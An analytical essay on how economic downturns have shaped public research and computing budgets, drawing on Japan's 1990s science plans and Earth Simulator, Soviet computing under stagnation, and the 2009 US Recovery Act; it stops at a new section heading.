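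The 2021 version of the study also examined how governments divided their research budgets between defence, space, health, economic development and other aims. It found no significant shift over the business cycle, even towards economic development, which includes telecommunications and industrial technology. That category is broad enough to hide a move from, say, farming to computing, but the data don't support the idea that recessions lead governments to redirect research money towards new industries.

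### Public investment under consolidation

Compute is mostly equipment and buildings, so evidence on public investment may be a better guide to it than evidence on research spending. The OECD's *Public investment* chapter defines public investment as spending on capital assets, including IT systems, roads, hospitals and schools. This spending averaged 8.3 percent of government expenditure in member countries in 2024.

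*Achieving geoeconomic goals by boosting the economy without raising the public debt* notes, citing earlier research, that governments can postpone or reduce investment more easily than other spending. Cancelling a planned road, for example, requires no layoffs and leaves few users to complain. Tomasone and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Larch and others, which found that governments with less fiscal room invest less.

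Their own work finds a similar pattern for research, with stronger evidence of causation. Because a recession could cause both austerity and research cuts, they used a dataset of tax rises and spending cuts that, according to policy documents, governments made primarily to reduce the deficit and not in response to the economic outlook. After these consolidations, research spending in state laboratories and universities fell sharply, both in absolute terms and as a share of public spending excluding interest. The fall was larger in less innovative countries.

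It is less clear whether investment suffers in the same way today. EU members have had to submit multi-year fiscal plans under the bloc's new budget rules. The OECD's *National fiscal plans under the new European Union fiscal rules* (2025) found that most of these plans have public investment growing faster than net expenditure, the spending total that the rules limit. But *Achieving geoeconomic goals* reports that more than a third of EU countries plan to cut nationally financed investment as a share of the economy.

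The two findings are compatible, since a majority can protect investment while a large minority cuts it. Both sources also report that larger consolidations go with worse prospects for investment. For a forecaster, how much a government needs to save is therefore much more informative than whether it is consolidating. Both findings describe plans, though, and a government that misses its deficit target may still cut investment to make up the difference.

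Recent totals are more encouraging. The ECB (2026) expected public investment in the EU to average 3.8 percent of GDP in 2025, up from 3.1 percent in 2019, and cited a forecast of around 4 percent for 2027. Government research budgets across the OECD grew by only 0.7 percent in 2023, then fell in 2024. The EU and the OECD cover different groups of countries, but the contrast suggests that a squeeze on science budgets need not extend to capital projects. A government can classify an AI supercomputer as infrastructure, which may currently protect its funding better than classifying it as research.

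Compute does have a weakness that roads lack, since computers improve so quickly that a finance ministry can present a delay as good value.

### Slow growth without a recession

Stagnation may be worse for research than recessions, although most of the debate over these statistics concerns recessions. The slopes for normal years apply whenever GDP grows, however slowly, and in most countries they clearly show research budgets growing more slowly when the economy does. There is weak evidence of this even among the leaders.

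The pattern is stronger in countries with high debt. In the 2021 version, Pellens and colleagues separated the four countries with the highest average debt, which were Japan, Greece, Italy and Belgium. Outside recessions, when GDP growth was one percentage point lower, growth in actual research spending was 1.36 points lower in these four countries and 0.38 points lower in the rest. During recessions, neither group showed a significant link between the two. A plausible reason is that a recession lets an indebted government justify more borrowing, while a decade of slow growth does not.

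If growth in a high-debt country drops from 2.5 to 0.5 percent and stays there, a slope of 1.36 implies that research spending grows 2.7 points more slowly each year. After five years, it is about 13 percent lower than it would have been. However, the estimate comes from year-to-year changes in four countries and may not hold for a lasting slowdown. Japan is the obvious country to check, but the data behind the estimate cover it only from 2005, well after its stagnation began. Kim's data cover the 1990s, and they place Japan among the countries whose governments spent more on research when the economy weakened.

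## Japan in the 1990s

Share prices in Tokyo peaked at the end of 1989 and had lost more than half their value by the summer of 1992, while land prices began to fall in 1991. Growth then stayed weak for a decade as companies and banks worked off their debts. The government responded with repeated stimulus packages, the first in August 1992, and public debt roughly doubled as a share of GDP by 2000. In April 1997 the government tried to reduce its deficit by raising the consumption tax to 5 percent. A large regional bank and one of the biggest brokerages failed that November, output fell in 1998, and the government returned to stimulus and bank rescues. Long-term interest rates declined for most of the decade, so borrowing remained cheap even as the debt grew.

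State spending on science and technology rose throughout this period. The fullest account is the *Study for Evaluating the Achievements of the S&T Basic Plans in Japan* (2004) by NISTEP, a government research institute. Its figures cover universities, state laboratories, research subsidies and related administration. "General expenditure" below means the national budget excluding debt service and transfers to local government.

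| Average per year, fiscal years | 1991–95 | 1996–2000 | 2001–03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, real | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| GDP growth, at current prices | 2.1% | 0.5% | −1.5% |
| Growth of general expenditure, regular budget | 3.6% | 2.7% | −0.3% |
| Growth of science spending, regular budget | 5.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

### A doubling decided before the stimulus

Japan's policy of spending more on research predated the stimulus. In April 1992, four months before the first package, the Cabinet decided to double public research spending "as soon as possible". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Proposes Doubling Funds Spent on R&D*, the aim was to answer foreign critics, who complained that Japan relied on Western basic science while its companies did not share their own research. Public research spending was then 0.5 percent of national output, compared with 1 percent in the United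 States. Japanese advisory bodies had been proposing similar increases since the mid-1980s, when the economy was booming.

The Cabinet set no date and voted no money. The commitment became firmer in November 1995, when the Science and Technology Basic Law took effect. Members of parliament had drafted it themselves, which is unusual in Japan. MEXT's *The Science and Technology Basic Law* (2011), an English translation from the education and science ministry, gives the law's purpose as raising the level of Japanese science and so contributing to the economy and to welfare. The law also provides for a Basic Plan. The first, adopted in July 1996, called for about 17 trillion yen of government research spending over the fiscal years 1996 to 2000. (Japan's fiscal year starts in April.)

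The 17 trillion yen was a target, and each year's funding still depended on that year's budget talks. The 1997 MEXT white paper set the target beside "fiscal reconstruction", which it also called an urgent priority. In *Japan Hopes to Double Its Government Spending on R&D*, a brief for the US National Science Foundation, Johnson (1997) calculated that research budgets would have to grow by about 10 percent a year to reach the target, compared with about 4 percent previously. She projected a budget of 4.15 trillion yen in 2000.

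Her figures for the regular budgets up to 1997, combined with NISTEP's totals, show how much came from supplementary budgets. NISTEP does not split the years 1998 to 2000, so the amounts marked "about" are estimates from its five-year totals and growth rates.

| Fiscal year | Regular budget, trillion yen | Supplementary budgets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2.02 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| 1992 | 2.13 | 0.10 | 2.24 |
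| 1993 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 2.82 |
| 1994 | 2.36 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| 1995 | 2.50 | 0.69 | 3.18 |
| 1996 | 2.81 | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| 1997 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1998 | about 3.1 | about 1.1 | 4.16 |
| 1999 | about 3.2 | about 0.6 | 3.76 |
| 2000 | about 3.3 | about 0.5 | 3.75 |
| 2001 | 3.47 | 0.61 | 4.08 |
| 2002 | 3.54 | 0.32 | 3.87 |
| 2003 | 3.60 | 0.00 | 3.60 |

The regular budget rose every year, even in 1997, a year of fiscal consolidation. Supplementary funding rose from zero in 1997 to over a trillion yen in 1998, when the economy shrank. The 1998 total was almost double the regular budget of 1992 and slightly above the level Johnson had projected for 2000. The total then fell by about a tenth.

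Over the five years, the government spent 17.6 trillion yen and met its target. Regular budgets supplied 15.3 trillion, so it would have missed the target without the 2.4 trillion from supplementary budgets. The government also revised what counted as science spending in 1996, which helped it meet the target. The regular budget rose by 12.5 percent that year, but NISTEP does not report how much of the rise came from the revision. Over the next four years, regular budgets grew by an average of 3.9 percent a year.

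### What the supplementary budgets bought

Most of the supplementary science money went on one-time purchases. In 1991–95, two-thirds of it went on buildings and equipment. In the first plan period the share fell to about 43 percent, but that was still around a trillion yen, nearly half of everything the state spent on research facilities. None of the supplementary money went on permanent staff. The share of all science spending that went on salaries fell from 26 percent in 1991 to 17.5 percent in 2000, partly because the government was also holding down the number of civil servants.

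Stimulus budgets also paid for projects that had little to do with economic recovery. In December 1998, three months after North Korea fired a missile over Japan, the Space Activities Commission approved about 33 billion yen of extra spending, partly to start research on reconnaissance satellites and partly to speed up rocket development (*Estimate of Additional Space Development Expenses for Fiscal 1998*, 1998). Together with an earlier round of about 28 billion yen, supplementary budgets that year added roughly a quarter to the 247 billion yen reported in MEXT's *Summary of the Fiscal 1998 Space Budget* (1998). The satellite spending was probably motivated by security, even though it looks countercyclical in the statistics.

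Science received roughly its normal share of the stimulus. In 1996–2000, supplementary budgets supplied 13.4 percent of science spending and 13.2 percent of general expenditure, and the two figures were also close in the periods before and after. The shift toward science came in the regular budgets, where science spending grew 2.9 percentage points a year faster than general expenditure. Over five years, that would raise its share by about 15 percent, though some of the increase reflects an accounting change in 1996.

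The first plan's results were uneven. MEXT's *White Paper on Science and Technology 2003* reproduces the government's own review, which found that competitive research funds had nearly doubled and that the state had met its goal of supporting 10,000 young researchers one year ahead of schedule. Some of those researchers then had trouble finding jobs. Despite more than 1 trillion yen of spending, national universities were still crowded and their buildings were still decaying, partly because graduate enrollment had grown so fast. The universities also had fewer research assistants than before. One would expect these problems when a government has plenty of one-off money but is reluctant to add permanent posts. A press report republished by EOmag, an Earth-observation magazine, adds that much of the plan's spending was denounced as pork-barrel.

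### When the supplements stopped

The second plan, for 2001 to 2005, aimed for 24 trillion yen of public research spending, this time including local governments. It assumed that this spending would equal 1 percent of GDP and that GDP would grow by 3.5 percent a year at current prices, but GDP shrank by 1.5 percent a year in the first three years. The target required an average of 4.8 trillion yen a year, but spending was 4.58 trillion in 2001, 4.36 trillion in 2002 and 4.06 trillion in 2003. To catch up, Japan would have had to spend 5.5 trillion in each of the last two years.

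MEXT (2020) confirms that the government had missed its research spending targets in every plan since the second, including the third plan of 2006 to 2010. The third plan fell short even though, as EOmag notes, officials had begun to count more kinds of spending starting with the 2008 budget, such as the purchase of satellite images for research. The government also remained optimistic about growth, and based the fifth plan's target of 26 trillion yen for 2016 to 2020 on the assumption that nominal GDP would grow by 3.3 percent a year.

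Public science spending fell from 2001 to 2003 because supplementary budgets shrank by 0.60 trillion yen, more than the whole decline. Regular science budgets grew slowly throughout, adding about 0.13 trillion yen over the two years, while local governments, which were short of money, cut about 0.05 trillion. No regular budget exceeded the 1998 total until the draft for 2019, at just over 4.2 trillion yen.

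This sequence also helps to explain why Kim found countercyclical spending in Japan, while Pellens and colleagues, whose Japanese data are later, found that spending in high-debt countries depended on growth. Japan seems to have moved from the first pattern towards the second as its debt rose and stimulus money ran out.

### State computing through the slump

These budgets shifted clearly towards computing. Based on NISTEP's shares, research on information and communications received about 56 billion yen a year in 1991–95, 146 billion in 1996–2000 and 171 billion in 2001–03. Its share of research money rose from 4.6 to 8.9 percent. Pellens and colleagues did not find such a shift on average across countries. The slump contributed more to some projects than to others.

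The Fifth Generation project began in 1982, during the boom. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted computers that could draw logical inferences from stored knowledge, using many processors at once. The project spent 54.15 billion yen and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. One of the resulting machines had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, which is run by Japan's main computing society. Many critics dismissed the project because it produced no commercial success. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the goal was to do basic research for international benefit, and never to make Japanese industry more competitive.

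The main project ended in 1992, just as the slump set in, but the timing is probably a coincidence. MITI had planned for it to last about ten years and it ran for eleven, an overrun that a government looking for savings would be unlikely to have allowed. Nakamura and Shibuya give an even later completion date, March 1995, presumably because they include follow-up work.

MITI's next large project was Real World Computing, which worked on pattern recognition, neural networks and parallel machines. It also began in 1992, too early for the stimulus to have caused it. An encyclopedia entry republished by Akarinohon mentions a neural-network successor to the Fifth Generation with similar funding, most likely this project. If that is right, the slump did not much change the size of MITI's flagship computing programme, and most of the growth in computing money went elsewhere.

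Some of the money went into the Earth Simulator, a supercomputer that the marine science agency JAMSTEC runs to model the climate and the Earth's interior. JAMSTEC's official history, *Development of Earth Simulator*, traces the project to Hajime Miyoshi, a government engineer. Miyoshi had led development of the Numerical Wind Tunnel, an aerospace computer that became the world's fastest in 1993, and he began planning a successor that year. He and the Science and Technology Agency were worried about a large American computing programme that had started in 1992, and climate scientists told him they needed about a thousand times more computing power. Prestige mattered too, because Miyoshi thought a state programme should be large and impressive, unlike the agency's many small software projects.

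In January 1995 Miyoshi guessed that a machine that could do a few trillion calculations a second would cost about 20 billion yen. The project started in April 1997, and the government chose NEC as the manufacturer that November. The final cost was 56.34 billion yen (around $450 million), slightly more than the whole Fifth Generation project. The machine was also much faster than the one Miyoshi had priced, reaching 35.86 trillion calculations a second in 2002. That was about five times the speed of the previous record holder, and the machine remained the fastest in the world for two and a half years.

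The slump affected how the state paid. The computer accounted for about three-quarters of the cost, and the agencies responsible couldn't fit that into their yearly budgets. They considered leasing half of the computer. The government then allowed them to use supplementary budgets for construction, and JAMSTEC credits this decision with getting the machine finished.

The slump brought in money for the Earth Simulator, a large computer that engineers had already designed. Without that money, the agencies might have leased part of the computer or built a smaller one. The slump did not cause the project, which was under way before the 1998 recession, or speed it up. The 1997 schedule called for construction in fiscal 2000 and 2001 and operation from fiscal 2002, and the machine opened roughly on schedule in March 2002.

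Japan also had the advantage of a domestic supplier, which most buyers of AI chips lack today. NEC made the machine in Japan, so much of the spending supported Japanese industry at a time when it had few other markets. In 1997 the United States imposed duties of up to 454 percent on Japanese supercomputers, which effectively closed the American market.

Miyoshi died in November 2001, shortly before the machine was complete, and his plan to build a successor by about 2009, capable of around a quadrillion calculations a second, lapsed. JAMSTEC attributes the delay in replacing the machine to his death. The lack of supplementary money by 2003 probably also contributed. Japan did not regain first place until the K computer in 2011.

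### Companies and innovative output

NISTEP found that Japan's total research spending fell as a share of GDP in the early 1990s. State spending was rising at the time, so the fall must have come from companies. Total spending began to rise again as a share of GDP in 1995.

The state did little to replace company research directly. Public money paid for only 1 to 2 percent of the research done in Japanese companies, compared with around 10 percent in the United States, France, Britain and Germany. The gap may be smaller because the Japanese statistics count only what companies themselves record as research income. Even so, most of the new money went to universities, state laboratories and public agencies. It barely changed the state's share of research funding in Japan, which was just under 20 percent in 1994 and 20.7 percent in 2002. Government advisers had expected a doubling of the budget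 to raise that share to about 29 percent.

Inventions did not rise as much as spending. In *Is Japan's Innovative Capacity in Decline?*, Branstetter and Nakamura (2003) studied Japanese manufacturing companies over the 1980s and 1990s, using national patent and research statistics and firm-level data. They concluded that research productivity, the innovative output from a given research effort, grew more slowly in the 1990s. They examined technology alliances with American companies as one remedy.

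This suggests that Japan's difficulty was not simply a shortage of research funds. It does not show whether the Basic Plan worked, because it concerns private laboratories and most of the plan's money came too late to affect patents in that decade. The government's own evidence of success is no stronger. MEXT's review mentions the Nobel Prize that Hideki Shirakawa won in 2000 for plastics that conduct electricity, but he made the discovery in the 1970s.

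### Did stagnation push the state into technology?

Years of weak growth may have convinced politicians that Japan needed new industries and should turn to science to create them. This fits the case made for the Basic Law. According to JAMSTEC, its backers argued that Japan could prosper in tougher international competition only if original research led to new industries. It also fits the budget figures. Science spending outgrew general expenditure by 1.8 points a year in 1991–95, 2.9 points in 1996–2000 and 3.4 points in 2001–03, so science gained priority as the economy got worse.

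The other explanation is that Japan was already trying to catch up with Western public research, and stimulus provided the money. The timing favours this explanation. The Cabinet adopted the doubling goal in response to complaints that Japan was rich but contributed too little, and it did so before the first stimulus package. Science budgets were also growing faster than the rest of the budget before the Basic Law existed.

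NISTEP credits the Basic Plan with 1.8 trillion of the 17.6 trillion yen the state spent on science in 1996–2000. This assumes that regular science budgets would otherwise have grown only as fast as general expenditure, but they had previously grown 1.8 percentage points a year faster. Had that continued, regular budgets would have totaled about 14.3 trillion yen instead of 15.3 trillion. The plan therefore accounts for at most about 1 trillion yen, or 6 percent of state science spending in the period, and part of that comes from the accounting change.

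The catch-up explanation therefore accounts for more of the rise, although stagnation probably helped turn a vague promise into a law with a target. Stimulus mainly determined when the money came and what it could buy. Stimulus money arrived in bursts, went largely to buildings and machines, and disappeared within a few years.

Japan's effort to catch up with American research spending faltered when money was short. After adjusting for prices, the American government's civilian research budget was 2.3 times Japan's in 1995 and only twice as large by 2000. American budgets then rose sharply, but growth in Japan's budget slowed, and by 2003 the American budget was again more than 2.2 times as large. This suggests that rivalry alone was not enough to drive Japanese spending.

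## Soviet stagnation and Soviet computing

The Soviet economy slowed for about two decades. This mattered because it left planners with less new output to divide among their priorities each year. But the country did not go through a recession of the kind that market economies have. Planners told factories what to make, so firms did not lose customers and lay people off, and there were more vacancies than workers. The government therefore had no unemployment to fight and no reason to pass emergency budgets like those that paid for so many Japanese laboratories and machines in the 1990s. Engineers did not become cheaper to hire, either.

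Estimates of how slowly the Soviet economy grew during the stagnation differ widely. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison, 2002) compares the official statistics with estimates by the CIA and by Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who criticised the official figures.

| Average growth per year | Official | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| 1960–65 | 6.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
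| 1965–70 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 1970–75 | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 1975–80 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 1980–85 | 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1985–87 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The first two columns leave out services to consumers, while the CIA's figures cover the whole economy. Harrison prefers the CIA's figures, with reservations. They show output per head growing by 3.5 percent a year from 1964 to 1973 but by only 0.9 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, with slight falls in 1975, 1979 and 1980. Between 1973 and 1989, Soviet output per head fell from 36 to 32 percent of the American level and from 49 to 41 percent of western Europe's.

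Soviet public finances held up better than growth. Until 1986 the deficit was about 4 percent of budget spending, according to a CIA estimate that Harrison cites, and foreign debt was not a serious worry. For most of the stagnation, then, Soviet leaders did not face the borrowing limits that force many market governments to cut spending.

### How money reached technology

Gosplan, the state planning committee, divided investment among ministries, each of which ran a branch of industry with its own factories and institutes. Military projects had priority. According to the introduction to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), computing became increasingly military as it matured, mostly because political leaders never understood its value for the rest of society.

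Planners set most production targets in rubles of output. A factory that stopped to learn how to make a new product risked missing its target, so managers had good reason to keep making the old one. Harrison notes that ministries also needed every factory's output to meet their own plans, so they never closed one for having obsolete technology.

In 1971, the Soviet computer industry made equipment worth 879 million rubles, 14 percent above plan, according to Soviet archives cited in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026). But factories beat the target mostly by delivering more parts to other factories in the same ministry and by making extra small machines for engineers. They built 450 of the older Minsk-32 computers but only 5 of the 20 planned machines of a new model, the R-20. The R-20 cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32 and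 was less powerful.

### Copying the System/360

The R-20 belonged to a family that copied the architecture of IBM's System/360, which was announced in 1964. The System/360 was a range of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers came in many incompatible types, and programs for them were scarce. In 1969 the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the state's commission on computing, judged that the country had as much software as the United States had had in about 1960.

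Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, later the chief designer of the ES computers, describes the decision to adopt IBM's architecture in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. In January 1967 a commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended the architecture so that Soviet machines could run IBM's programs. The government approved a development plan that December, and five East European allies joined the project over the next year or so. In the autumn of 1969 Bashir Rameev, the deputy chief designer, proposed switching to a similar design sold by the British company ICL and Siemens, because both were willing to help. His opponents replied that too much work was already done and that IBM had better software. In December 1969 the radio industry minister and a group of leading scientists decided to stay with IBM, and Rameev left the project.

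Przhijalkovskiy recalls that nobody proposed an alternative in January 1967. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov conclude that the authorities ignored other options from leading scientists. Their account is probably more reliable, because it rests on declassified documents and Przhijalkovskiy had a career to defend. But the two accounts may describe different stages of the debate.

In *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) found that the decree of 30 December 1967, whose text became accessible in 2025, planned a large expansion of the Soviet computer industry. Annual output was to rise from 432 million rubles in 1968 to 2.1 billion in 1975. Over those eight years the industry was to make 24,300 computers, build 40 plants and rebuild 56 more. Many historians instead treat the decree as the moment when the state gave up on its own computers.

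Most of the planned funding never came. In June 1969 a senior party official reported that funding was 2.8 times smaller than planned. Builders had finished 90,000 of the 126,000 square metres of floor space due in 1968. In March 1971 another official wrote that, of about a dozen planned computer plants, three were nearly complete, two were in the draft of the next plan, and six others had no funding. Bodrova and colleagues blame the shortfall on a change of priorities. They also think the state chose to copy IBM mainly to free money for new oil and gas fields in western Siberia and elsewhere.

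These cuts came before the stagnation. The economy was growing by almost 5 percent a year in the late 1960s, according to the CIA's figures, so the leadership was choosing between priorities while it had plenty of new output to distribute.

The IBM-compatible family, by then called ES, did better once it was in production. Przhijalkovskiy reports that in the 1970s Gosplan and the government's military-industrial commission supported it with substantial investment, including four new computer plants. The Soviet Union and its allies eventually made more than 15,000 ES machines. Economic growth was fading in this period, so computing seems to have gained priority as the economy weakened.

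The machines were still late. The first model passed its tests in 1971, a year after IBM had announced the successor to the System/360. The fastest Soviet model in the first series, completed in 1973, performed about 450,000 operations a second, about as many as a Soviet computer from 1964. Przhijalkovskiy believes that supervision of the designs by defence ministry inspectors made the machines heavier, more expensive and slower to develop. The ministry bought no more than a fifth of them, so civilian customers paid most of the extra cost.

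### The network that the Politburo would not fund

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer specialist, first thought of connecting the country's computers, and later sent a proposal to Nikita Khrushchev, according to the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016). Viktor Glushkov, who headed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began work on a more ambitious version in the early 1960s. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS, would have collected data from workplaces across the country and used computer models to help planners match supply with demand. He presented it to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes the plan partly as a response to ARPANET, the internet forerunner that the United States had launched a year earlier.

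The Politburo refused to fund the full system, and ministries kept installing their own computer centres with no national network to connect them. The historian Slava Gerovitch gives political reasons for the network's absence in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Benjamin Peters develops the argument in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), where he describes how agencies that were supposed to cooperate competed for control of the project. Factory managers also had reasons to dislike the project. As Harrison explains, they hid spare machinery and workers from the planners so that they could meet their targets more easily, and a network that gave planners accurate data would have exposed those reserves.

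Slow growth is a poor explanation for the refusal, because output per head rose by 6.7 percent in 1970, one of the best years of the period. Peters told the BBC that Soviet military networks were working throughout these years, which suggests that technical difficulty was not the main obstacle either. The comparison is imperfect, because the armed forces also had priority for equipment.

Civilian networks were still rudimentary almost two decades later. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* (Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott, 1989) describes one that linked research institutes in nine cities. Its line between Moscow and Novosibirsk worked about nine hours a day and carried 2,400 bits a second, roughly a page of text every ten seconds.

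### Elbrus and the speed gap

Soviet engineers continued to design their own fast computers for defence and science. The leading developer was the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow. Its BESM-6 of 1964 came close to the best foreign computers of its generation. The institute's next major line was Elbrus, a family of machines with several processors each. *The institute of precision mechanics and computer technology and the El'brus family* traces many of Elbrus's design ideas to the American company Burroughs, but also finds original features.

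The table compares Soviet speeds reported by Goodman and colleagues with the usual peak speeds for American machines of about the same date. The Soviet speeds are in millions of instructions per second and the American speeds are in millions of arithmetic operations per second, so only large differences mean much.

| Soviet machine | Peak speed | American machine | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6, 1964 | 1 | CDC 6600, 1964 | about 3 |
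| Elbrus-1, 1979 | 12 | Cray-1, 1976 | 160 |
| PS-2000, 1983 | 200 | Cray X-MP, 1982 | about 400 |
| Elbrus-2, mid-1980s | 125 | Cray-2, 1985 | about 1,900 |

Peak speed rose 12-fold in the 15 years between the Soviet BESM-6 and Elbrus-1, or 18 percent a year, compared with about 50-fold in the 12 years between the American CDC 6600 and Cray-1, or 39 percent a year. Goodman and colleagues attribute the long gap before the Elbrus-1 to over-ambitious designs, some of them hard to mass-produce, and to changes of leadership in 1973 and 1974. They do not mention a shortage of money. Although the PS-2000 looks competitive in the table, it was difficult to program, it worked with short, imprecise numbers, and its users were mostly geologists.

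The difference in quantity was at least as important. In the late 1960s Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, warned that the United States made 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union, with 65 times the total computing power. The average American machine was therefore only about three times as powerful, and most of the gap came from the number of machines. Goodman and colleagues estimate that by the late 1980s fewer than 75 Soviet high-speed systems built after 1977 were in use, including perhaps three or four Elbrus-2s. Cray alone had installed more than 200 machines, and even its oldest were much more powerful than nearly all the Soviet ones. Most Soviet scientists still relied on the BESM-6, which had gone out of production around 1977, or on modest ES machines.

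Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, tried to close the gap with investment. The plan for 1986 to 1990 gave much more of it to machine building, the industry that supplied other factories with equipment, and in April 1987 he called supercomputers a top priority for science and the economy. Wolcott and Goodman's *Soviet high-speed computers* (1990) reports that several new designs followed in three years, along with approval to mass-produce some earlier ones. But computers take years to develop. The Elbrus-3, with a planned speed of a billion instructions a second, was due as a prototype in 1990 and in series production by 1995. The Cray-2 had already passed that speed in 1985, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

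### What held Soviet computing back

Poor components did the most visible damage. Chips for the first ES machines arrived six to eight months late and cost far more than on the world market. The most powerful planned model missed its 1972 date because the electronics ministry had not developed the parts. By 1984, large IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi computers contained an advanced type of chip that, according to Przhijalkovskiy, Soviet factories never mass-produced during the third generation of ES machines. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* put Soviet magnetic disks about a decade behind American ones. Disks and printers were in such short supply that many customers received computers they could not fully use.

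Western export controls made this worse, since Soviet engineers had to copy the System/360 without proper documentation or a working example. But the embargo had gaps. In 1971 the director of the centre that coordinated the ES project complained to Leonid Brezhnev that Soviet allies were building Western chips into their machines. IBM was offering Czechoslovakia used System/360 computers at a quarter of their original price. Harrison attributes more of the problem to the Soviet Union's own isolation. Factories there faced little foreign competition and saw few foreign ideas, which would have slowed them even without an embargo.

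Rivalry between ministries partly caused the component shortages. The Academy of Sciences designed many of the fastest computers but had no factories, so it depended on industrial ministries to build them. Those ministries often had to redesign the machines first, and they depended on the electronics and chemical ministries for chips and materials. The Academy could not give orders to any of them. Bodrova and colleagues found that when the ES project fell behind, each agency blamed the others in its reports. In 1972 the radio ministry delivered six R-20 computers without software to organisations under the instruments ministry, and the computers never went into operation.

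The effect of money is harder to isolate. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) cites research by Loren Graham which found that the health of Soviet science in general depended more on ample funding than on intellectual freedom. In computing, the funding shortfall after 1967 explains why the state built too few plants. It explains later failures less convincingly, because by then the state was paying for factories and machines but could not get enough chips, disks or software to use them well. Spending more on computers alone would probably have produced more incomplete computers, and although more money for chip plants might have helped, it would have taken many years to do so.

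### The collapse after 1991

The end of the Soviet Union affected research far more than the stagnation had. Output per head fell by 2.9 percent in 1990 and by 15.7 percent in 1991, according to the figures Harrison uses. In Russia, the largest successor state, total research spending dropped from about 2 percent of GDP in 1990 to less than 1 percent by the middle of the decade, while GDP itself shrank by more than a third. Research therefore lost more than two-thirds of its funding in real terms. Research staff fell from about 1.9 million in 1990 to 1.1 million in 1995. Most institutes stayed open but often paid wages late, and many scientists emigrated or found better-paid work.

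Computing lost its main support when the ministries and the planned defence orders disappeared. Organisations began to retire their ES machines, and Western computers were now easy to import. The Elbrus designers survived as a company, and Diefendorff (1999) found the core of the team still together after more than 40 years, designing a processor to compete with one from Intel and Hewlett-Packard. A design group can continue with salaries and some equipment, which cost much less than running the factories and computer centres the Soviet state had paid for.

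The fall in oil income after 1986 weakened the Soviet state's finances, but it was not the only shock. The state then broke apart, central planning ended, and so did the Cold War, which had justified much of the spending. A government that lost oil income today but kept its institutions and rivals would probably cut much less.

The stagnation before 1991 is the better guide to what a long slowdown does. Soviet computing was a high enough priority to keep getting new plants and projects through about fifteen years of weak growth, yet it fell further behind the United States. A government that protects its compute budget during a stagnation may therefore still fall behind the frontier. Staying near it depends on whether the government can get good chips and put them to use, and even a determined state may not be able to solve those problems with money.

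## Stimulus and austerity after 2008

The recessions that followed the 2008 banking crisis began within a few months of each other, which makes them easier to compare than the slumps in Japan and the Soviet Union. Most rich countries spent more on research in 2009 and 2010. Some kept raising their research budgets after that, but Spain cut its own by more than a third.

### The American stimulus

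In February 2009, Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, then estimated to be worth $787 billion. *A Renewed Commitment to Science and Technology* (2009), a budget summary from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, counts $18.3 billion of that as research and development. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development Funding* gives $22.7 billion, which includes related activities.

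| Agency | Regular research budget, 2009, $ billion | Recovery Act, $ billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 29.7 | 10.4 | 35% |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 4.9 | 2.9 | 60% |
| Department of Energy | 10.6 | 2.4 | 23% |
| NASA | 10.4 | 0.9 | 9% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 75% |
| Department of Defense | 81.6 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
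| Others | 9.3 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Total | 147.1 | 18.3 | 12% |

The Recovery Act provided almost nothing for military research but added 29 percent to the regular budget for civilian research. Before the crisis, civilian research received about 2.5 percent of federal spending outside defence. Its share of the Recovery Act was 2.3 percent, or roughly 3.6 percent excluding the tax cuts. Civilian research funding therefore grew mainly because the package was so large, as in Japan in the 1990s, and any shift in priorities was modest.

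The agencies committed the money quickly. *ARRA Increased Federal Research and Development and R&D Plant Obligations* (Yamaner 2012) reports that they had signed grants and contracts worth $10.1 billion by the end of September 2009 and another $9.1 billion in the following year. About 15 percent went to buildings and fixed equipment, compared with only 2 percent of regular research money. Universities received 59 percent of the first year's research money and companies 8 percent, so little of it directly replaced the research that companies had stopped doing.

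Federal research funding from outside the Act rose by about 3 percent in 2009, so the stimulus added to growth rather than offsetting a cut. Yamaner had calculated that without the Act, funding would have fallen by 2.9 percent after inflation, but the Air Force had left out a large amount of weapons development. An erratum later put the missing defence spending at $7.7 billion, which the 3 percent figure includes.

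Some of the money went to President Bush's 2006 plan to double basic research funding over ten years. The plan covered the NSF, the Energy Department's science office and NIST, and the Act gave the three agencies $5.2 billion, almost half of what they had received in 2008. OSTP then projected that their funding would reach $19.5 billion in 2016, twice its 2006 level, but it fell well short.

### An agency that began with stimulus money

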